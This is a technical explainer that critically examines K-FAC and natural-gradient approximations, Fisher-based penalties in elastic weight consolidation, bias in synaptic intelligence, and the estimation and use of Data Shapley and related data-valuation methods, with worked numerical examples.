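If K-FAC trains networks well because it is close to the natural gradient, the exact natural gradient should do at least as well. Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, tested this by building on earlier work that made exact updates computable for small sets of data. Suppose the Fisher is estimated from D datapoints, and let J be the matrix whose D columns are their gradients, scaled so that F = JJᵀ. The Woodbury identity then gives

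(F + λI)⁻¹v = (1/λ)[v − J(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀv]

The matrix to invert on the right-hand side has only D rows and columns. With a batch of 100 images and one sampled label for each, it is 100 by 100, however many parameters the network has. The update is exact for the Fisher matrix of that batch, but the batch is only a sample of the data.

Benzing trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST for ten epochs with batches of 100, tuning the settings of each optimiser separately. K-FAC's training loss was about 10 to 20 times lower than the exact method's. The result on MNIST was similar.

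K-FAC averages its matrices over recent batches, so it might have outperformed the exact method by using more data. Benzing therefore restricted K-FAC to the current batch, and in another run used larger batches to estimate the exact method's Fisher, but K-FAC still performed better. He then cut the training set to 1,000 images, which let him compute the gradient, the Fisher and its inverse without sampling. Here the exact natural gradient beat ordinary first-order training, as theory would suggest, but K-FAC beat both.

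Ignoring the links between layers does not explain K-FAC's advantage either. K-FAC still trained better than the exact method in a one-layer network, which has no such links. In a three-layer network, it also beat a version that used the exact block for each layer.

The advantage disappeared when Benzing changed the damping. Instead of adding λ to the whole matrix, K-FAC normally damps its two factors separately:

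standard: A ⊗ S + λI

heuristic: (A + λ_A I) ⊗ (S + λ_S I), with λ_A λ_S = λ

Multiplying out the second expression gives two extra terms, λ_S A ⊗ I and λ_A I ⊗ S, which are typically much larger than λI. With standard damping, K-FAC performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent.

The extra terms weaken the effect of S. Suppose λ_A is 1, λ_S is 0.0001, and A has an eigenvalue of 100 in the directions of interest. If the eigenvalue of S falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the curvature with standard damping falls about fiftyfold, from 0.0101 to 0.0002. With heuristic damping it only halves, from 0.0202 to 0.0102. The update then depends mostly on A, which contains activations but no derivatives of the loss.

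Benzing argues that this explains K-FAC's performance. Removing S entirely gives a first-order method that he calls FOOF (Fast First-Order Optimizer). Gradient descent moves each weight along its own gradient. FOOF chooses the change in a layer's weights so that the layer's *outputs* move along their gradients, as nearly as possible for all the datapoints at once. Suppose a unit has one input and its output should change by 1. If the input is 10, gradient descent changes the weight by 10 and the output by 100. If the input is 0.1, it changes the weight by 0.1 and the output by 0.01. With little damping, FOOF changes the output by about 1 in both cases.

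Several results support this account. Heuristic damping made K-FAC's updates more similar to FOOF's. When Benzing followed a K-FAC training run and recalculated its steps without S, scaled to the same length, the recalculated steps lowered the loss on the current batch at least as much as the originals. When FOOF was used for the whole training run, it often beat K-FAC, including with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and it took about two thirds of the time per update in the fully connected network. But K-FAC did slightly better overall on a set of autoencoders, so similarity to FOOF may not fully explain its performance.

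The experiments have other limits. Benzing tuned and compared the methods on training loss and left a proper study of generalisation to later work. He says, though, that lower training loss usually came with better validation accuracy. He also kept the damping constant during each run. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), a second-order method's model of the curvature can quickly become much too low as the parameters move away from the point where it was fitted. Exact natural gradients might therefore gain more than K-FAC from damping that adapts during training.

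The comparison still shows that K-FAC's success at training is poor evidence that A ⊗ S is close to F. Hong and colleagues also note that some of K-FAC's approximations help optimisation directly, as well as making the calculation tractable.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which uses Fisher information to keep important weights near their old values. The derivation for task A followed by task B is as follows.

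1. Write the posterior over the weights given both datasets. Up to a constant, log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A). Everything the data from task A can contribute is in the last term, so training on B would not need those data if this term were known exactly.
2. Apply the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces p(θ | A) with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ_A. Then −log p(θ | A) is approximately ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A) plus a constant, where H is its Hessian at θ_A.
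3. Replace H with the number of examples times F. This assumes nearly perfect predictions on task A and ignores the prior.
4. Set every entry of F off the diagonal to zero.
5. Replace the number of examples with an adjustable strength c.

The network then minimises

L_B(θ) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B.

The fourth step can protect the wrong directions when the effects of two weights are strongly correlated. Suppose the old task depends almost entirely on the sum of two weights a and b, both trained to 0, and its Fisher matrix is

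| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.99 |
| b | 0.99 | 1 |

The curvature is 1.99 if both weights move together and 0.01 if one rises while the other falls. The diagonal version has curvature 1 in every direction, so it penalises the harmful joint movement about half as much as it should and the nearly harmless opposing movement 100 times as much as it should.

Now let the new task have loss ½(a − 1)², so that it needs a to be 1 and does not depend on b. With c = 1 and the old loss exactly quadratic, the two penalties give

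| Penalty | a | b | Old task's loss | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fisher | 0.98 | −0.97 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The full penalty lets b compensate for a, while the diagonal penalty results in a higher loss on both tasks. Adjusting c does not fix this. A diagonal penalty strong enough to reduce the old task's loss to 0.010 leaves a at 0.14 and the new task's loss at 0.37.

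EWC nevertheless worked well in the original experiments. It let a network learn a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, while errors grew only modestly. It also let a single network learn several Atari games, though the network did not match ten separately trained ones. With ordinary training, a single network never retained more than one game.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher estimate directly, which the game scores could not do. They trained a network on one game and added noise to its weights. Scaling the noise by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher, making it largest for the weights with the smallest Fisher values, harmed performance less than uniform noise did, so the diagonal contains information about which weights matter. But noise confined to directions that should have no effect according to the Fisher did as much harm as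 the inverse-Fisher noise. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

### The penalty for a third task

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping two penalties, one centred on the weights learned after task A and the other on those learned after task B. Huszár objected to this in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018). His longer derivation in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) shows that the two penalties count task A twice, because the weights learned after B already reflect the penalty for moving away from those learned after A.

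Suppose a model has one parameter θ, task A's loss is ½θ² and task B's is ½(θ − 2)². Training on B with the penalty for A gives θ = 1, which also minimises the sum of the two losses. A single penalty with curvature 2 centred on 1 correctly summarises both tasks. Keeping a separate penalty for each task instead gives ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)², whose sum has its minimum at 0.5, closer to task A's minimum at 0. Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher values from all earlier tasks.

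He also pointed out that tuning the penalty strengths could partly offset the bias, so experiments might never reveal it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, defended the original penalty as "empirically valid". Both the defence and Huszár's objection can be right, because a penalty can reduce forgetting without being the Laplace approximation used to justify it.

### The empirical Fisher and other shortcuts

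The original paper did not explain in detail how to compute the Fisher, and many later implementations use the *empirical Fisher*, which takes the gradient for the training label instead of averaging over labels drawn from the model. Despite its name, this is not a sampling estimate of F. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) stress in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the training labels come from the data and not from the model's predictions. More data will therefore not generally make the empirical Fisher match F.

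In the coin model, the empirical Fisher for a toss that came up heads is (1 − p)²:

| Predicted probability of heads | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The Fisher gives the less confident prediction about 9 times as much weight as the more confident one, and the empirical Fisher gives it 100 times as much. If one toss in a hundred came up tails where the model gives heads a probability of 0.99, the Fisher and the empirical Fisher would agree on average. But a large network can predict every training label correctly. The empirical Fisher is then too small by an amount that varies between examples, and retuning c can correct only a uniform shortfall.

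Kunstner and colleagues found that the argument that the empirical Fisher converges to the Fisher as a model comes to fit the data well requires strong assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice, and applies only near a minimum. Even in simple linear regression, the empirical Fisher distorted the updates so much that their directions were worse than those of plain gradient descent. They accepted that methods based on it often work, and suggested that it may help by adapting to gradient noise rather than curvature.

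Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the Fisher diagonal for EWC, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes. The crudest method, which popular software libraries use, combines the gradients in a batch before squaring them, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel to 0 instead of contributing 1 each. The table gives the average final accuracy over 30 seeds at each method's best penalty strength, with standard errors for CIFAR-10.

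| Computation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training data | 99.12% | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| One label sampled from the model | 99.12% | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12% | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher, batches of 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 667 s |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% ± 1.34 | 627 s |

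On MNIST the best accuracies hardly differed, but the batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact version did. A researcher who copied the penalty strength from another paper could therefore get a poor result without knowing why.

Van de Ven describes the exact computation as substantially better on CIFAR-10, but the evidence is weaker than his wording suggests. The exact computation leads the empirical Fisher by 1.6 percentage points, or about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. The batched version still achieved 90% of the exact version's improvement over training without EWC. His advice to save time by computing the exact diagonal on fewer examples is sound regardless. Using 500 examples adds sampling error but still estimates the same quantity, and it took no longer than the batched version.

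### The bias in synaptic intelligence

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) introduced synaptic intelligence, an alternative to EWC that measures each weight's importance over the whole of training instead of at the end. Importance depends on how much the weight contributed to the fall in the loss. The method multiplies the weight's gradient by the change in the weight at each step, adds up these products over training, and rescales the total.

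The exact calculation needs the gradient over all the data, but the method uses the gradient from the same small batch that produced the movement. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) showed that this creates a bias. Let the full gradient be g and the batch's random error be σ, and suppose each step moves the weight by g + σ, ignoring the sign. The exact product of gradient and movement is g(g + σ), which averages g². The method computes (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the variance of σ. If g is 0.1 and σ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the correct average is 0.01 and the computed one is 1.01.

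Benzing separated the two parts by building an unbiased version, which used a second, independent batch for the gradient, and a bias-only version, which used the difference between the two batches' gradients. That difference is pure noise and should contain no information about a weight's contribution.

| Version | Shuffled-pixel MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
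| Unbiased | 96.3% | 72.5% |

The bias alone did as well as the original method or slightly better, and removing it lowered accuracy. The unbiased version still worked fairly well, so the intended quantity has some use. But the success of synaptic intelligence is not evidence that it measures what each weight contributed to learning, just as low training loss does not show that K-FAC is close to the Fisher. For influence functions, by contrast, Hong and colleagues found that closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave better attribution scores.

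Benzing explains the result by showing that, with the Adam optimiser that synaptic intelligence normally uses, the bias is roughly proportional to the square root of the diagonal Fisher. If this explanation is right, larger batches should hurt synaptic intelligence because they reduce gradient noise and therefore the bias, even though they make the method's estimate of its intended quantity more accurate. With batches of 2,048, synaptic intelligence's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell from 74.4% to 70.0%. A version that Benzing designed to directly measure the square root of the Fisher reached 74.4% with the same batch size.

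## Data Shapley estimated by sampling

Leave-one-out retraining can undervalue duplicated data. Suppose a training set has three examples, A, B and C, and A and B are duplicates. A model trained on A, on B or on both scores 0.9, and adding C to any training set raises the score by 0.05. Removing either A or B doesn't change the score because the other remains, so both have a leave-one-out value of 0, although the model would lose nearly all its performance without the pair. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an example's effect over training sets of every size.

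### The Shapley value and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. A *utility function* v gives a score v(S) to every subset S of the n players, with a score of 0 for the empty set. The *marginal contribution* of player i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

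The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the contributions at each subset size, then averages over the n sizes.

It is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The values add up to the score of the full set of players.
- *Symmetry.* Two players who contribute equally to every subset have equal values.
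- *Dummy player.* A player who never changes the score has a value of 0.
- *Additivity.* If a score is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the formula to training data and called the result *Data Shapley*. The players are training examples, or groups of them, and v(S) is the test performance of a model trained on S. Their claim that the last three axioms alone determine the formula up to a constant factor is too strong, because leave-one-out values also satisfy those axioms. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, describe a family of such values, called *semivalues*, of which only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency. They also note that many uses of data values need only a ranking, for which efficiency matters little.

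An equivalent definition is easier to sample. Put the players in a random order, add them one at a time and record how much each one changes the score. The Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all n! orders. For the three examples above:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
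| C, A, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The duplicates share the credit equally, and the three values add up to 0.95, the score of the full set.

### Sampling permutations

*Permutation sampling* averages a player's contributions over m randomly drawn orders instead of all n! possible orders. Every order is equally likely, so the expected contribution of player i in a single draw is exactly φᵢ, and the average of m draws has the same expectation. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any m, provided that v always gives the same score to the same subset, and all of its error comes from sampling.

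A standard bound gives the number of orders that is enough to bring one player's estimate within ε of its Shapley value with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here r is the length of the interval that contains all the player's contributions. With r = 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, m is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 orders. Each order requires training up to n models, so 1,000 examples could require about 18.4 million.

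*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses r = 1 when the utility is accuracy. That is correct if adding an example never lowers accuracy. If adding one can lower accuracy, contributions can range from −1 to 1, so r is 2 and the bound rises to about 73,800 orders. The bound covers only one example, and covering all 1,000 at once with 95% confidence takes about 53,000 orders even with r = 1.

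An error of 0.01 is also large compared with the values themselves. If the full dataset scores 0.9, efficiency implies that 1,000 examples have an average value of 0.0009. Under the bound, reducing the error to 0.0001 requires 10,000 times as many orders, or about 184 million. The bound is loose because most contributions are far smaller than 1. If an example's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.01, then 10,000 orders give a standard error of 0.0001, but this would still take up to ten million trainings.

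Wu and colleagues found this problem in practice when they estimated the values of images from FashionMNIST with a naive Bayes classifier, using 1,000 orders and repeating the calculation 50 times. For 20 of the images, the estimates varied so much relative to their own size that the researchers considered them unsuitable for pricing data. They propose *stratified sampling*, which samples subsets of each size separately and draws more from the sizes at which contributions vary most. This reduces the variance without changing the quantity being estimated.

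Another remedy is to pair each order with its reverse. In the example with duplicates, A comes before B in exactly one order of every such pair, so the orders A, B, C and C, B, A are enough to give all three exact values. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) review both techniques in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*. They warn that approximation error, which they divide into variance from random sampling and bias from leaving some subsets unexplored, can make Shapley values unfit for their intended use. But leaving subsets unexplored causes bias when the algorithm systematically skips certain contributions, as it does under truncation, and not when it chooses the subsets at random.

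### How truncation affects rare examples

Later examples in an order tend to change the score less, because the model has already learned most of what the data can teach it. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop early. Their algorithm, *truncated Monte Carlo Shapley*, works as follows:

1. Train on the full dataset and record its score.
2. Draw a random order and add the examples one at a time, retraining after each addition.
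3. When the current score comes within a chosen tolerance of the full score, stop training and record a contribution of 0 for every remaining example.
4. Repeat with new orders until the averages settle.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the example with duplicates stops as soon as A or B has been added, because the score is then at least 0.9 and the full score is 0.95. C receives its 0.05 only when it comes first, in two of the six orders:

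| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Truncated value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.017 | 0.917 |

C loses two thirds of its value and the duplicates lose none, so the values no longer add up to the full score. Drawing more orders does not correct this, because 0.017 is the exact average under this rule.

An example can lose much more of its value in a large dataset. Suppose that 999 ordinary examples are largely interchangeable, and that any 50 of them bring the score within the tolerance. One rare example raises the score by 0.005 whenever it is added, perhaps because it is the only example of an unusual case. It receives credit only if fewer than 50 ordinary examples come before it, which happens in 5% of orders, so its estimated value falls from 0.005 to 0.00025. If the ordinary examples together contribute about 0.9, they average about 0.0009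 each, so the rare example ranks far below the average when it should rank far above it. Someone who deleted the lowest-ranked data would remove one of the most useful examples.

If adding data never lowers the score, the bias can lower an example's value by no more than the tolerance, because the contributions skipped in any order add up to less than that. For a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, this bound is about ten times the average value and would allow most examples to lose all their value. The bound fails if some examples lower the score. A contribution of −0.3 may then cancel a skipped contribution of 0.3 earlier in the same order, and neither would show up in the distance from the full score.

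Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the uncertainty in the test score, which they measure by resampling the test set. With 1,000 test items and an accuracy of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.0095. They argue that there is no need to estimate values more precisely than this. But a marginal contribution is the difference between two models' scores on the same test items. The two scores share much of their sampling error, so their difference can be far more precise than either score.

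Checks of the approximation were encouraging but narrow. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, which are small enough for exact calculation, the truncated and exact values had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995. On synthetic sets of 100 and 1,000 points, evaluating only the first quarter of each order gave a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated estimates. A correlation over the whole dataset is weak evidence of accuracy on a handful of rare examples, and data drawn from one smooth distribution may contain no such examples.

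### Random and shortened training

Permutation sampling is unbiased for a fixed utility function, but a neural network's score also depends on its random seed. Wang and Jia suggest defining v(S) as the *expected* performance of a model trained on S. Because the Shapley value is a weighted sum of these scores, training once on each sampled subset with a fresh seed still gives an unbiased estimate, and training noise adds only sampling error. Fixing the seed would change the quantity being estimated, as it does for MAGIC.

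The added sampling error can be severe. Wang and Jia took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, mislabeled a tenth of them, and trained a small convolutional network on each sampled subset with five seeds. The five resulting sets of values differed only in training noise. The average rank correlation between them was 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Fewer than 10% of the images that should have been in the top half of the Shapley ranking stayed there in all five runs.

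They propose the *Banzhaf value* instead, which gives every subset equal weight:

Banzhaf value of i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Banzhaf value's average rank correlation between runs was 0.856, but it measures something different from the Shapley value. It weights all subsets equally, and most subsets contain about half the images, so with 2,000 images it measures an image's effect on models trained on roughly 1,000 others. It also violates efficiency, the requirement that the individual values add up to the value of the full set. If three duplicate images are worth 0.9 whether used alone or together, each has a Shapley value of 0.3 but a Banzhaf value of 0.225, so the Banzhaf values add up to 0.675 instead of 0.9.

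Wang and Jia explain the difference in stability with a *safety margin*, the smallest change to the scores that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. If τ is the smallest average difference between the two examples' contributions at any subset size, the margins for 20 examples are τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf. These margins measure the total change across all 2²⁰ subsets, and training noise also adds up across them. Independent noise with standard deviation s in each score has a total size of about 1,024s, so the Banzhaf guarantee holds only if s is below about τ/2. The margins also describe the worst case, in which the changes fall on the subsets where they do the most harm.

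The experiment does not show that exact Shapley values would be as unstable as the estimates. It used 50,000 samples for each method. If each sample is one subset to score, the Shapley estimator gets only 25 full orderings of 2,000 images, and so 25 contributions per image. The Banzhaf estimator reuses every subset for every image. It compares the average score of the roughly 25,000 subsets that contain the image with the average score of the roughly 25,000 that don't.

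Suppose that the full dataset raises accuracy by 0.5, so that the average Shapley value is 0.00025, and that repeated runs on the same subset have a standard deviation of 0.01. The effect of this noise on one image's estimated value would be:

| Calculation | Typical error from training noise |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, 25 orders | 0.0028 |
| Banzhaf value, 50,000 reused subsets | 0.00009 |
| Shapley value, every subset trained once | 0.00001 |

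The noise in the first row is about 11 times the average value, enough to scramble a ranking, while in the last row it is only 4% of the average. Most of the instability therefore probably came from estimating Shapley values with so few contributions, not from how the Shapley value is defined. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their results depend on the estimators as well as the values. They also prove that the Banzhaf value has a real practical advantage, because it is the only known data value that allows this kind of reuse.

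The figure of 0.856 does not measure closeness to the exact Banzhaf values either. All five runs used the same subsets, so an unlucky choice of subsets would have affected them all in the same way and could even have increased their agreement. Stable rankings are useful only if they also separate good data from bad, which Wang and Jia tested separately by using the values to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. They flagged the lowest tenth of each ranking and measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Data Banzhaf beat Data Shapley on eight datasets, lost on four and tied on one. On the three image datasets, Data Banzhaf scored between 0.16 and 0.22, while flagging a random tenth would score about 0.1.

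Some methods reduce the computation needed for each score by training for less time. Ghorbani and Zou's *Gradient Shapley* goes through the training examples once in each random order, taking one gradient step per example and recording the resulting change in performance. The learning rate is tuned for this single pass. With such short training, the average change no longer converges to the Shapley value for fully trained models, so the method estimates a different quantity. The correlation between Gradient Shapley and truncated Monte Carlo values was between 0.90 and 0.97 for logistic regression on synthetic data, 0.62 for a convolutional network on FashionMNIST and 0.57 for a flower classification task. Computing Data Shapley within one training run is another way to reduce the computation.

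Replacing the model with one that needs less compute can change the values even more. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers. The rank correlation between the values from logistic regression and those from a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged only 0.32. The values measure how useful the data are for a particular learning algorithm, as judged by a particular test score, so the ranking from a model that needs little compute may not be informative about the ranking from one that needs much more.

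### Using the values to select data

Ghorbani and Zou reported several cases in which Data Shapley values helped them improve a training set. In one, they collected 1,155 images of skin lesions through web searches, expecting many to be mislabelled or irrelevant. They removed the images with negative values and gave more weight to those with high values. The model's accuracy on images labelled by experts rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

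Other researchers found that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values worked no better than choosing at random. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even with exact values, as it would in Heidari and colleagues' example with four groups of data. Suppose three clients hold data for a task whose test items come equally from three sources, P, Q and R. In one case, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 each have data from both P and Q, and client 3 has data from R.

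| Clients used for training | Score with separate sources | Score with overlapping sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. Someone choosing two clients therefore cannot tell from the values whether the choice matters, or that clients 1 and 2 are a poor pair when their sources overlap. The Shapley formula loses this information because it reduces the 2ⁿ − 1 separate scores of an n-player utility function to n values.

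Wang and colleagues turn this into a general theorem about rules that use only the Shapley values to decide which of two datasets is better. For any such rule, the worst-case probability of being right when the first dataset is better and the worst-case probability of being right when the second is better add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. However, the worst case covers every possible utility function, including many that no real learning algorithm would produce, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that Data Shapley usually fails.

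Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which it succeeds. If replacing any bad example with any clean one never lowers the score, the clean examples have the highest Shapley values and form the best subset of their size. Selection is also optimal for every subset size if

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the examples in S, each example has a fixed weight wᵢ, and f is an increasing function. Examples can then have diminishing returns as a group, but no example can be redundant with one particular example and complementary to another.

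Their experiments fit this account. They used training sets of 200 examples and trained with logistic regression, which removes most of the training noise. On clean data, the subsets Data Shapley chose were sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were wrong, Data Shapley came close to the best random subset or beat it. This pattern also helps explain the success with skin lesions, because web searches return images of very uneven quality.

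The experiments alone do not rule out estimation error. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues estimated the values from 40,000 scores, or about 200 full orders, which may be too few to rank clean examples that differ only slightly. But the example with three clients has no estimation error, so sampling more orders cannot fully solve the problem.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failure to two losses of information. A single value does not show *which* test items an example helps with, and adding up the values ignores whether the chosen examples help with the same items. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each validation item. This takes no extra training, because every trained model has already been scored on all the items. NASH then builds a subset M by repeatedly adding the example that most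 increases

−Σ_u exp(−λ φ_u(M))

where φ_u(M) is the sum of the chosen examples' values for validation item u, and λ is a positive constant that the user sets. The exponential makes further help with an item count for less once the subset already does well on it.

In the case with overlapping sources, clients 1 and 2 each have values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for items from P, Q and R, and client 3 has 0, 0 and 1. All three still average 1/3, but the separate values show that clients 1 and 2 overlap. With λ = 1 and one item from each source, clients 1 and 2 together score −1.74, while clients 1 and 3 score −1.58. NASH therefore ranks clients 1 and 3, the pair that covers all the sources, higher, as it does for any positive λ.

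Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small classification and regression datasets and on fine-tuning two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. They report that it beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size in their main tests on unaltered data. It still did best when they added wrong labels, even though ordinary Data Shapley improved. They judged the subsets by validation performance, which NASH is designed to raise, so its advantage on new data may be smaller.

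NASH can start from the same trained models and sampled orders as ordinary Data Shapley, so its advantage cannot come from a smaller sampling error in the scores. The advantage suggests that much of Data Shapley's failure on clean data comes from reducing each example to one number and adding those numbers up. For the language models, Tian and colleagues also estimated the values using a faster substitute for full fine-tuning. The resulting selections were useful for the real models, but this does not show that the values were close to those that full fine-tuning would give.

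An analyst can check for these failures separately. If a second set of random orders and seeds gives a different ranking, the estimates need more samples. If the rankings agree but the selected data perform poorly, the cause may be truncation, a substitute utility or the Shapley value itself. Wang and colleagues test for the last of these, without further training, by fitting their formula with fixed weights to the subset scores already collected. In their experiments, Data Shapley selected well when the fit was close, but a poor fit was less informative because it sometimes selected well then too.

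## Data Shapley computed within one training run

Estimating Data Shapley by sampling requires training models on thousands of subsets, which is impractical for language models. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) proposed *In-Run Data Shapley*, which calculates the values while a single model trains. They acknowledge that it measures what an example contributed to one particular model, rather than how much the example helps a learning algorithm on average, as the retraining version does.

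### A separate game at each step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights by subtracting the learning rate η times the sum of the gradients for a batch of examples. In-Run Data Shapley treats each update as a game between the examples in the batch. The score of a subset S is the fall in validation loss if only S had contributed to the update:

vₜ(S) = L(wₜ) − L(wₜ − η Σ gₜ(z))

The sum runs over the examples z in S, L is the validation loss, wₜ stands for the actual weights before step t, and gₜ(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z at those weights. An example outside the batch gets a Shapley value of 0 for that step. An example's in-run value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. By the efficiency axiom, the in-run values of all examples add up to the total fall in validation loss.

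Suppose a model has one weight w that starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the validation loss and each training loss are ½(w − 1)². The first step trains on example A, and the second trains on an identical example B.

1. At w = 0 the gradient is −1, so A moves w to 0.5. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and A's value is 0.375.
2. At w = 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, so B moves w to 0.75. The loss falls to 0.031, and B's value is 0.094.

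Retraining gives the two examples equal credit. If removing an example means skipping its step, training on either one alone lowers the loss by 0.375, and training on both lowers it by 0.469, so each has a Shapley value of 0.234. The in-run method gives A four times as much credit as B only because A came first.

The summed score of a subset can differ from the loss change of a run that used only that subset, although Wang and colleagues suggest interpreting it as that change. In the example, B's summed score is 0.094, but a run on B alone would lower the loss by 0.375. The two values differ because the game at step two starts from w = 0.5, which the run reached only because of A.

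### First-order and second-order formulas

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, so even one step's game takes a lot of computation to solve exactly. Wang and colleagues simplify it by assuming that each step is small:

1. A small change δ in the weights lowers the validation loss by about −∇L(wₜ)·δ.
2. The update from subset S is δ = −η Σ gₜ(z), so vₜ(S) ≈ η Σ ∇L(wₜ)·gₜ(z).
3. Each example now adds the same amount to every subset, so its average contribution is that amount:

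first-order value of z at step t = η ∇L(wₜ)·gₜ(z)

In the two-step example, this gives 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.125 for B. They add up to 0.625 instead of 0.469 because the formula does not account for the slope flattening during each step.

The third step of the derivation works for any average over subsets, so Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are identical in the first-order game. The axioms that distinguish the Shapley value therefore don't affect the result. Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed the same sum of gradient products in 2020 as the ideal form of TracIn. It seemed to require too much computation, so their practical version used a few saved checkpoints and, in their implementation, only the last layer's gradients. At first order, Wang and colleagues contributed a new interpretation of the sum and a faster way to compute it without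 these shortcuts.

The second-order formula adds a correction for curvature:

−(η²/2) gₜ(z)ᵀ H Σⱼ gₜ(j)

where H is the Hessian of the validation loss and the sum covers the whole batch, including z. The correction contains an interaction between each pair of examples, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. In the two-step example, it subtracts 0.125 from A and 0.031 from B, which recovers the exact values because the loss is quadratic.

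Now suppose A and B are in the same batch. Together they move w from 0 to 1, and the loss falls by 0.5:

| Calculation | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First-order formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second-order formula | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The Banzhaf value is also 0.25, because it splits pairwise interactions equally, as the Shapley value does. The two values are therefore still identical under the second-order formula.

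Wang and colleagues say that an example's value falls if the training set contains many similar copies, but the correction lowers the value only when the copies are in the same batch. In the two-step example, A keeps its full 0.375 even though B repeats it at the next step.

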